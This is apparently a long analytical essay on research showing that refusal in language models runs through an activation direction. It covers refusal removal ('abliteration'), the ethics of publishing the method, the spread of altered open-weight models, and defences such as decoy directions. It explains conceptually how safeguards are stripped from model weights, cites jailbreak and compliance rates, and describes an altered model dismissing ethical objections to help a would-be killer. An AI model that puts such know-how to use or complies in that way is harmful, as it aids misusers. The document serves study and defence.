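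Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list three health benefits of yoga. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview the team posted online in April 2024, two months before the paper, gives stranger examples. When asked for five books on machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that this would be unethical because machine learning can be used for malicious purposes. When asked why games are useful in education, it warned that they can be addictive. A reading list is not unethical, so the model seems to have been pushed into refusing and then to have generated a reason for the refusal.

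Suppressing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests that they normally refused. For the preview, the team tried this on 100 such requests and scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that judged whether the text was unsafe. They needed both checks because an intervention can damage a model so badly that it repeats one word endlessly. The phrase search would count that output as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, but the classifier would mark it as safe.

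The team also found that anyone with a model's weights could make the suppression permanent by editing them, without further training.

After the edit, most models scored within the margin of error of their original results on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. But all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The edit may therefore have also made the models less cautious in answering these questions.

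Part of the drop came from the way the 2024 team found the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made the same measurement on seven models, six of them newer, and found that suppressing a direction found by the 2024 method lowered TruthfulQA scores by between 3 and 8 points. When they searched for directions that disturbed other behaviour as little as possible, the drop was 40 per cent smaller on average, but it did not disappear in any of the seven models.

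The paper also linked the direction to a known kind of jailbreak, in which an attacker adds odd-looking text to the end of a harmful request. Arditi explained in a comment on the preview that the signal stays strong across the words of the request but is much weaker at the end of the input, where the model starts its answer. He suggested that a monitor could therefore check the whole input for the signal and catch the harmful part even when the model is about to comply.

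### What the result showed about safety training

Meta and other developers had put a great deal of work into safety training, using people to write and grade answers on many kinds of harm. Arditi and colleagues found that the resulting refusals all depended on one direction, which a single intervention could switch off. The same intervention could stop a model from refusing to write a phishing email and from refusing to explain how to make a bomb, even though the reasons for those refusals can seem separate.

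The team also found traces of the direction in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet safety-trained. These models' activations already differed between harmful and harmless text along roughly the same direction. Safety training therefore seems to connect refusal to a distinction the model had already learned. This fits the view that safety training leaves a model's underlying abilities in place, and it may help explain why the training is so easy to undo.

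The experiments show that refusal is fragile when someone can access the model's internals, which users of a hosted model can't do. The team made no claim about what the direction represents, writing that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could name. They also did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request or turns it into a refusal, and they were not certain that the pattern would hold in future models. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, the original demonstration was in English.

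### One direction or several

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that one direction can control refusal, but not that refusal consists of that direction alone. Wollschläger and colleagues ran an automated search for other directions with the same effects and found many. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions formed a cone with up to five dimensions, and moving along any direction inside the cone affected refusal. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

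Several directions in a model can control one behaviour. Even two directions at right angles might be ways of reaching a single mechanism, just as walking north-east and walking north-west both lead further north. Wollschläger and colleagues found signs of this, since suppressing one direction also weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if suppressing either one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In a small Gemma model, suppressing several together produced more compliance than suppressing one. This result is good evidence of separate mechanisms, because suppressing a second direction that acts on the same mechanism should add very little. It also fits the team's failed circuit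 search in the Llama 2 model, which still refused without the components they had found.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treated the instruction as harmful. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This partly answers a question Arditi and colleagues left open, but results differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models. In two, refusal appeared to depend on a harm signal, though only one of those findings was based on an intervention. In the third, refusal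 responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) make the most useful attempt to reconcile all this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests that assume the model has a body. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2, each one raised the refusal rate above 90 per cent for both harmful and harmless requests.

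The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. One direction made the model say it had no body, another made it say it did not understand, and others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues traced the similar effects to a core of internal features that the 11 kinds share, and the differences in style to more specialised features. Suppressing directions had less uniform effects. With the direction for safety refusals suppressed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the vague or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues tested three models, each with between seven and nine billion weights, and make no claim about much larger ones.

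The 2024 paper's title was too strong as a description of the mechanism, though its experiments hold up. This matters more to defenders than to attackers, because someone who wants to remove refusals needs only one direction that works, and the paper supplied it. A developer who protects only that direction may leave attackers several other ways to remove refusals.

### The case for publishing

Arditi and colleagues knew they were publishing a way to disable a safeguard, and they defend the decision in a short ethics statement. Their argument has four premises.

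1. People could already remove refusals from open-weight models by training them further.
2. The new method only "marginally lowers the bar" and does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.
3. The language models of the day posed a relatively low risk of misuse, although this could soon change.
4. Evidence that safeguards are fragile would inform policy and future research.

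The April post had gone further and said that publication introduced no new risk. It gave the additional reason that every model in the study had a public base version with no safety training.

The first premise was true, as Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) had shown six months before the preview in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The original Llama 2 model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and after further training it refused 5. The work took one graphics processor and less than $200, and scores on two general tests did not fall. Other groups got similar results with smaller models and very few examples.

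But Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered model, the training data and the exact method to make their work harder to copy. By 2024 it was public knowledge that further training could remove refusals, and a skilled person could have worked out how, but the best-documented demonstration did not include what a less skilled person would need.

The point about base models is weaker, because a public base model was less useful than a chat assistant without refusals. A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer requests, so getting useful help from one takes more work. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests.

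### Whether the change was marginal

"Marginally" is fair if we consider only money. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of altering a 70-billion-weight model at under $5. That is about a fortieth of Lermen and colleagues' $200 ceiling, but $200 would not have stopped anyone with a serious plan. The new method was also not clearly cheaper than the best version of the old one. In July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reduced the cost of further training a model that size to under $2.50, although the training still relied on thousands of harmful examples.

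The larger reduction was in the data and skill required. Further training needs a collection of harmful requests with harmful answers, which someone has to write or generate, and a person who can run a training job without damaging the model. The 2024 method needed neither the harmful answers nor the training. The ethics statement mentions both reductions but still calls the difference marginal.

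Whether the paper's effect was marginal depends on what its users could already do. Suppose 1,000 people want a chat model that never refuses. Ten of them can assemble the harmful examples and run the training, and 100, including those ten, can manage the simpler method. The paper saves the first ten a few dollars and perhaps a few days, but it lets the other 90 do something they could not do before. Those 90 are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and they are left out if we count only the savings in money and time for people who could already do the job.

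Nanda thought at the time that it hardly mattered if an easier method let more people remove refusal from a model. Anyone who really cared could already do so with further training, and with open-weight models one such person is enough, because everybody else can download the result. This is a strong argument about one popular model. It is weaker when developers release dozens of models a year in many sizes, since someone must then repeat the training for each. An easier method means that more models get altered, and sooner. In a later comment on the April post, Nanda wrote that there had been real demand and that he had been wrong about this, though he still thought altered models would have been available either way.

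The team also linked a runnable demonstration from the preview. The preview's ethics section defends disclosing the method but does not consider the demonstration separately, though the case for it is different. Publishing the result without the demonstration would have kept most of the scientific value, because other scientists could have tested the finding from a written description with a little more effort. People who could not have written the code themselves gained the most from it, and more of them would have been hobbyists or misusers than experts.

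Perhaps to their credit, the team did not argue in their statement that someone else was about to publish the same finding, although they had some basis for saying so. After the preview appeared, researchers who had published a 2023 paper on steering models objected that they had already shown the effect. Arditi replied that their paper had not reported getting past refusals, and that their public demonstration covered only one request on one model. He accepted that the preview should have cited them. If another group was that close, the finding would probably have come out within a year or so. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as an excuse for publishing, but it lowers the estimate of how much the paper changed.

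Telling developers privately before publication would have achieved little. Nobody could repair the model copies people had already downloaded, and in April 2024 developers had no established fix to build into their next models.

### Whether the warning was worth having

The first and fourth premises weaken each other a little. One more demonstration was not much of a warning if everyone already knew that refusals were cheap to remove, and if policymakers did not know, some misusers may not have known either. Both premises can still be true, because legislators and people who alter models read different things.

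California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and a widely read guide to the bill linked to the preview within a week. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Nanda later wrote that the paper probably did make people more aware of how fragile open models' safeguards are, but that he did not know whether this had led to any change.

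The paper's account of the mechanism was more useful to defenders than its warning. Lermen and colleagues had already alerted developers to the problem by showing that a model's refusals could be removed. Arditi and colleagues showed where in the model the problem lies, which gives developers something to monitor or reinforce. Later defences build on this account, among them *HARC* (2026), a training method that ties a model's harmfulness and refusal directions together. By December 2024, when Arditi and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the account's usefulness to defenders was a better reason for having published than any of the four premises.

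### A judgement based on weak models

The third premise was reasonable in 2024 for the most serious harms. Lermen and colleagues also described the misuse risk from current models as limited, citing RAND and OpenAI studies of biological attacks. Those studies were not very relevant to fraud or harassment, where a model can be useful without rare expertise. One of the harmful answers in the April preview was a phishing email written by a model with seven billion weights.

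However, the method is not limited to the models of 2024. People can try it on every open-weight model released after the paper. The relevant risk therefore comes from all the models on which the method will work, and those available at publication are likely to be the least capable of them. The ethics statement comes close to this point with a warning that the risk could become significant in the near future, but the warning does not affect its conclusion.

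Arditi and colleagues could answer that their argument never depended much on the third premise. If people can also remove refusal from future models by further training, the paper adds little to the danger however capable those models become. This is partly right. But the marginal risk of a publication is roughly the number of extra people who misuse a model because of it, multiplied by the harm each of them can do. Having further training as an alternative lowers the number of extra misusers but not the harm each can do. If the paper leads to 50 extra misusers a year, the added harm is small when each can only write slightly better scam emails, but large when even one can get competent help with a pathogen.

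So the judgement should be relied on for only a fairly short time. About 14 months after the paper, OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss-120b scored above the expert baseline on one set of questions about biological threats. The claim of "relatively low" now needs fresh evidence, although that score does not show that such a model could guide an attack.

Nobody can withdraw the 2024 paper, and there would be little point in trying. But an outdated judgement about risk matters when researchers decide whether to publish a more effective method or release its code. Researchers have not always reassessed that risk. For example, Joad and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 ethics statement that people could misuse techniques like theirs to suppress refusals, and they say they reduced the risk by concentrating on analysis and using existing public data. They do not estimate what a current open-weight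 model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

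## Open models with their refusals removed, 2024 to 2026

Within weeks of Arditi and colleagues previewing their finding in 2024, hobbyists were using it to make and post versions of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refused. They called the technique "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The press now uses the word for any alteration that stops an open-weight model from refusing. By late 2026 anyone could download one of thousands of altered models, pay a company for access to one, or make a new one with free software.

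Some of these altered models would have been made without the paper, even though their name comes from its method. Some recent open models refuse so little that removing their refusals hardly matters. Counting altered models is much easier than finding out what people have done with them.

### Thousands of altered models on one platform

People usually download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website where developers post them. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

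The count of tagged uploads is a rough measure of supply. Uploaders choose their own tags, so it leaves out altered models that nobody tagged. It probably also counts many models several times, because people repost them in compressed formats that run on cheaper machines. One altered copy of a good model can serve everybody who wants it, so 6,500 uploads need not be more dangerous than 600.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" makes this rule hard to apply to a model that answers everything. Such a model will write malicious code for anyone who asks, but the person who altered it may only have wanted help with a crime novel.

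In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The maker of the altered version had advertised it for offensive cyber work. Another altered version by the same maker stayed up under a name that didn't mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker says this version refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models that other makers openly advertised for attacks, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

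Hugging Face enforced its rule unevenly even judged by makers' own advertisements, which are a weak standard. Someone could post the same file twice, once for "offensive cyber" and once for "unrestricted research", and only the first would clearly break the rule. If Hugging Face removes models based on their descriptions, makers will change the descriptions. If it removes every model without refusals, it will also remove small, weak ones that scientists use to study refusal. I think a rule based on what a model can do would make more sense than either approach, but Hugging Face would have to test models before acting on them.

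Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the finished product to everyone. Banning one website would inconvenience people who can download a model but can't alter one, who are probably the majority, though it would not stop determined criminals.

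### Access by subscription

Large open models are free to download, but running them takes expensive hardware. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimated that the hardware for GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper and faster relative of GLM-5.3, costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Hardware for the largest open models costs far more. In July 2026 Hadley called size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because the barrier disappears once someone with enough hardware offers an altered model as a service.

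Within two months, a company was openly selling subscriptions to open-weight models whose refusals it had permanently removed, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*. At that rate, the price of the cheapest hardware in jyn's estimate would cover more than 20 years of subscription. The service is aimed at security teams that simulate attacks and at developers who need artificial training data. Mills also reports that independent testers got instructions for dangerous activities from it.

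Criminals could buy something similar before the 2024 paper. In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext reported that a seller on a criminal forum was offering subscriptions to a chatbot without safeguards, built on an open model from 2021. The 2026 service, by contrast, operates openly and can use much better models.

A subscription service is in one way easier to control than a download, because it has an operator. The operator can keep records, check customers and close accounts, and a court can order it to do so. Hadley wants companies that run altered models at scale to carry out such checks. An altered model on a private computer has no outside operator, so it suits people with the most to hide, but subscriptions reach more people.

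### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

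Anthropic tested the released model, GLM-5.3, and published the results on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One test used known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each model had to write a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

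The 12 per cent is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of flaws exploited. The public version of this test contains 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were probably ten at each. The 50 successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or that it exploited most of the 41 occasionally. The second result would be much more useful to an attacker who can retry.

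In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6, while the earlier GLM-5.2 scored zero. The difference between the two GLM models is weak evidence on its own. The most worrying result came from a single session, described by Vonk, in which GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a popular browser while an Anthropic researcher spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

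Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards and got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques, including refusal removal. They report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Part of the reason is that outsiders don't have Claude's weights and so can't remove its refusals.

The original GLM-5.3 refused about 90 per cent of the harmful requests in three public collections. After Anthropic removed its refusals, it refused 3, 2 and 12 per cent, according to Wright (2026) in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*. Stokel-Walker reports that the altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The alteration undid whatever Z.ai had achieved in its two extra weeks. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

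Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that open models are dangerous. Wright argues that American fears about open-weight models are at least as much about competition at home as about safety. But the main findings don't depend on trusting Anthropic. The collections of requests are public, anyone can download GLM-5.3, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

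The exploit test also measures something different from the refusal tests. The 12 per cent result shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but not how much removing refusals added, because a model may write exploits on request before anyone alters it.

### Side effects of removing refusals

The evidence suggests that removing a model's refusals usually damages it slightly. If the damage were severe, fewer people would want the altered models. In the 2024 experiments, the main loss was on a test of common falsehoods, and Fasano and colleagues found no significant loss of capability in their altered GLM-5.3.

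Hadley is more doubtful about the largest models, saying the outcome is uncertain and performance often suffers. He cites July 2026 work by Aleksander Fafuła, who found that removing refusals also changed how models from several families make decisions. An ordinary ability test could miss this change, because a model might answer as many science questions correctly as before and still give more reckless advice about money.

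The altered GLM-5.3 kept some trace of its safety training. Wright describes a passage of reasoning in which the model considered ethical objections to helping a user who wanted to kill people, then dismissed them and decided to help. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But one example can't show how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

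Jailbreaks seem to damage a model's answers more than refusal removal does. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the most effective public jailbreak CAISI tested tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's replies to malicious cyber requests. Someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model therefore has a reason to prefer refusal removal, which gets past the refusals without garbling the request.

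Side effects also matter in safety testing. A tester who removes a model's refusals to measure its dangerous knowledge will underestimate the danger if the removal damaged that knowledge. The loss may be large in the subject being tested but too small to show in an average across subjects.

### How much the 2024 paper caused

Models that never refused were circulating almost a year before the paper's preview. In May 2023, the programmer Eric Hartford was publishing "uncensored" versions of open chat models, trained on conversations without refusals. That October, researchers removed the safety behaviour from a commercial hosted model by fine-tuning it on ten examples for a few dollars. Some of the 6,500 models on Hugging Face therefore don't draw on the work of Arditi and colleagues, though the published total doesn't show how many.

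The models tagged "abliterated" use a method that came from the paper. Software developed by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann automates a later form of the same idea. But without the 2024 method, some of the people who used it would have trained their models further to remove refusals.

The method's advantage over further training grows with the size of the model, because training a model takes more memory than running it. The method also lets people keep up with new releases. According to jyn, an altered GLM-5.3-Flash was online about a week after Z.ai released the original. Hadley reports that people have removed refusals from large open models within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

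How much the paper is to blame for this depends on how soon someone else would have published the method. Another group had already come close, so a delay of about a year seems a reasonable guess. In that case, the altered models of 2026 would exist without the paper, and its own effect would be an extra year of easy refusal removal, from 2024 to 2025, when open models were much weaker, plus any head start it gave people writing the software. That is a better defence than the 2024 ethics statement's argument that the method made removing refusals only marginally easier, but it depends on the guess about rediscovery. If nobody else would have found the method before 2029, the paper would be responsible for most of the convenience that misusers enjoy now.

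Open models may also refuse so rarely that removing their refusals adds little. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly describes its tests of other recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

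CAISI also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits step by step without an openly malicious purpose. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's refusals depend much more on the stated purpose than on the work itself, as with many of the models in the counter-terrorism pilot. If so, the kind of task SaferAI set would explain why its result at first looks quite different from CAISI's.

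Removing a model's refusals probably changes little for cyberattacks. Someone who wants an exploit can ask for one without saying why, and exploit development looks much the same whether the purpose is attack or defence. An attacker may still find an altered model more convenient, since they don't have to word their requests carefully over a long piece of work.

The effect is larger for requests that are hard to disguise. When jyn asked Z.ai's hosted GLM-5.3-Flash how to build a pipe bomb, it refused. The public collections that Anthropic used contain many such blunt requests, and removing refusals raised compliance on them from roughly 10 per cent to around 90 per cent or more. If the paper made altered models more common, it most helped people who want help with violence and don't know how to disguise their requests. Those people also tend to have little technical skill, so a ready-made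 download is more useful to them than to a professional hacker.

CAISI found that unaltered GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Evidence of availability and evidence of harm

There is much less evidence of what people have done with altered models than of what they can get. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

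Lambert was less sure by the end of the month. During October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. However, a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and defenders who use AI to look for flaws will also find more of them. The disclosures also do not show that anyone used an altered model, or that a model with its refusals intact would have been less useful.

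The absence of known attacks is weak evidence too. Operators have records of how their hosted models are used, but nobody monitors a model on a private computer. Anthropic monitors Claude, so it could report in September 2026 that people had tried to use Claude to develop biological weapons and software for guided rockets. If people had carried out 20 serious attacks with altered local models, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of identifying the model in each case, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that they had identified none. Counts of known incidents will therefore make hosted models look worse than local ones, even if misusers prefer local ones.

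Hadley thinks attackers have reason to prefer open models with their refusals removed. An altered model on private hardware requires no account and keeps no logs for a company to inspect, and no provider can withdraw it. He worries less about terrorist organisations than about individuals who radicalise themselves, for whom small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long exchange. The cases of AI-assisted violence that his organisation has recorded involve at least 11 different tools, but that count does not show how often attackers used a model without refusals.

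Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. They consider many predicted threats hypothetical. Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning, including that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools, but he counts altered models among those tools.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Hadley shows that altered models would suit terrorists, while the sceptics ask whether terrorists have changed what they do. Lack of information is often not what holds an attacker back, and a model without refusals supplies no materials or practice, though perhaps some encouragement. The present evidence better supports the sceptics' account of what has happened so far. Relying on that account for long would be a mistake, because the models have improved quickly and arrests and prosecutions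 lag behind events by months or years.

### Who needs a model that does not refuse

Weidmann objects to the idea that an altered model is meant for harm. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker, and he calls the safety training that his software removes "censorship". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, he also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He may well be right about most users, though he has an obvious interest in saying so and there is no public data to check his claim. Even if most users are harmless, the danger depends on what the rest can do.

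The best example of legitimate need is Hugging Face's response to a break-in by AI agents in the summer of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Defenders have to analyse malicious code and work out how an intruder got in, and their requests look a lot like an attacker's. Refusals can therefore delay defenders when they most need to act quickly. Woodward, who worries about the free distribution of altered models, also considers them effective tools for security professionals who investigate flaws.

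But this case supports only access to models that refuse less, a weaker claim than Weidmann's. GLM-5.2 would already do a great deal of cyber work without alteration, and a security team doesn't need a model that will also explain how to poison someone. Companies can instead give vetted defenders more permissive access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the organisations that received it found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Large organisations will get approved more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, and a team attacked before it has applied may have to wait.

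Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of altered models do not outweigh the risks, partly because their makers lose control of them on release. Her objection is stronger for altered versions of GLM-5.3 than for those of a small model from 2024. Both may help a security team in similar ways, but the newer model's worst uses are much more harmful, and nobody can recall it if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

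Arditi, whose work made much of this possible, told Stokel-Walker: "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to Stokel-Walker, Arditi would like to see a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed, with researchers studying how people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. His position has shifted somewhat since the 2024 ethics statement.

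His proposal may be hard to carry out because the common core that Joad and colleagues found may make it difficult to relax one kind of refusal without affecting the others, although suppressing the direction for safety refusals did leave many other refusals in place. Even if customisation works well, anyone with the weights can remove the remaining refusals. Customisation would mainly help people who want a model for a particular legitimate purpose and currently download one with no refusals because nothing in between is available. If many of them switched, Hugging Face could more easily justify taking down the versions with no refusals.

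## Defences built on the study of refusal

The 2024 method for removing a model's refusals starts by comparing the model's average activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. As a defence, several teams published ways in 2026 to alter a model before release so that this comparison gives a misleading result. Other researchers have used refusal removal to test older kinds of safety training, or have built detectors to find signs of harm in a model's activations even when the model complies.

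### Decoy signals

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction in place and add a stronger, false signal. They choose a few small units inside the model that contribute little to its output and reprogram them to respond strongly to harmful requests. These units push the activation at right angles to the refusal direction, so they interfere little with refusal. They also create a large difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. An attacker who compares these averages mostly finds the decoy, and removing it leaves most of the refusal mechanism working.

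Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 20 at right angles to it. The direction the attacker finds is then about 84 degrees from the refusal direction. At 90 degrees, it would have no component along the refusal direction.

Decoys also have to be well chosen. When the researchers used random directions at right angles to the refusal direction, the attack still produced 72 per cent compliance in Llama 3 8B, compared with 85 per cent with no defence. They therefore trained the decoys by repeatedly simulating the attack and adjusting them so that it changed the model's answers less. With trained decoys, compliance fell to 1.8 per cent.

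The table gives results for six families of models as percentages. The first two columns of figures show how often the models complied with harmful requests after the basic form of refusal removal. The last two show how often the models, before any attack, answered harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Compliance after attack, no defence | Compliance after attack, with decoys | Harmless requests answered, no defence | Harmless requests answered, with decoys |
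|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 1.8 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 5.0 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 8.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 2.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 |

The models lost little general ability. None dropped more than 1.3 points on a standard knowledge test, though Llama 3's conversation rating fell from 7.9 to 7.4 out of 10.

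One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor, whereas the defences that retrain the whole model took one to 15 hours. Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 settings for each of the main models, which would take about an hour per model at that speed, still short enough for a developer to do before every release.

The defence did less well against an automated tool that tries many variations of the attack and keeps the most successful. The tool got 88.7 per cent compliance from the undefended Llama 3, 18 per cent from the version with decoys and 1.3 per cent from the best retrained version, which was made with a method called RepBend. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining spreads refusal across many weights, while their own edit changes only a few and so leaves an attacker less to overcome.

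They also tested attackers who knew about the decoys and kept repeating the measurement on the defended model. None of the defences held up well against these attackers. Compliance reached 65 per cent at worst with the decoys, compared with 58 per cent for RepBend and 75 per cent for circuit breakers, a well-known retraining method from 2024.

The 1.8 and 18 per cent results come from a version with one simple decoy per layer. The 65 per cent result comes from a different version with eight varied groups of decoys, which better resists an attacker who removes several directions. However, adding varied groups makes each decoy signal weaker. In one test, going from one group to four raised compliance under the basic attack from 10 to 27 per cent, so a developer would have to guess which attacker to prepare for.

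Among ordinary jailbreaks, compliance with those that add odd-looking text to a request fell from 27.7 to 1.7 per cent, perhaps because they work by weakening the same refusal signal. Compliance with those that reword the request persuasively fell less, from 55.1 to 37.5 per cent.

All these tests leave out attackers who train the model further or who have a copy from before the defence was added. Further training is the older way of removing refusals, and it is also inexpensive. Leaving out attackers with an undefended copy matters even more, because most of the open models people use today are already public in that form.

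### Disguising the refusal signal

A month earlier, in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, the independent researcher Truong (2026) had proposed changing the refusal signal itself. Truong edits the layers that produce the signal so that they output a faint random pattern instead, then adjusts the later layers to respond to that pattern as they did to the original signal. The model should refuse as before, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests becomes harder to measure from outside.

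Truong tested two models. In the table, a higher refusal score means a model is more inclined to refuse, and the score can be negative. The other two rows are percentages of correct answers.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, disguised | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before the attack | 10.0 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Refusal score after the attack | 5.7 | 7.8 | −16.0 | −1.3 |
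| School mathematics | 70.2 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 33.6 |
| General knowledge | 69.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 69.3 |

In Llama 3, the disguise preserved about half of the refusal score that the attack would otherwise have removed, with almost no side effects. The improvement in Gemma 2 was much larger, but the score stayed negative, and Truong accepts that the attack still partly succeeded. Gemma 2 also lost two-fifths of its score in school mathematics, which Truong attributes to the heavier edit chosen for that model during the search for good settings. Few developers would accept such a loss, since their users would notice it every day and the protection only matters when somebody attacks the model.

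Truong tried only one attack. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at J.P. Morgan compare seven defences across five attacks and eight models, and present a defence of their own. Their defence retrains a model until harmful and harmless requests no longer differ much along the refusal direction, while preserving its refusals and ordinary answers.

Brugere and colleagues noticed that a broken model can look safe because gibberish is harmless. They therefore score a model by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm score under attack, a measure of how well the model answers, and the share of its general knowledge that it keeps. Qwen2.5 7B with no defence scores roughly 0.50 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.47. Truong's disguise almost eliminates the harm, but only about 53 per cent of the answers address the question. The disguised model scores 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, which is worse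 than the unprotected one.

Truong's method averaged 0.38 across the models on which it ran, the lowest of the seven defences. Undefended models averaged 0.47, and the J.P. Morgan method averaged 0.80. Each of the six rival defences scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models.

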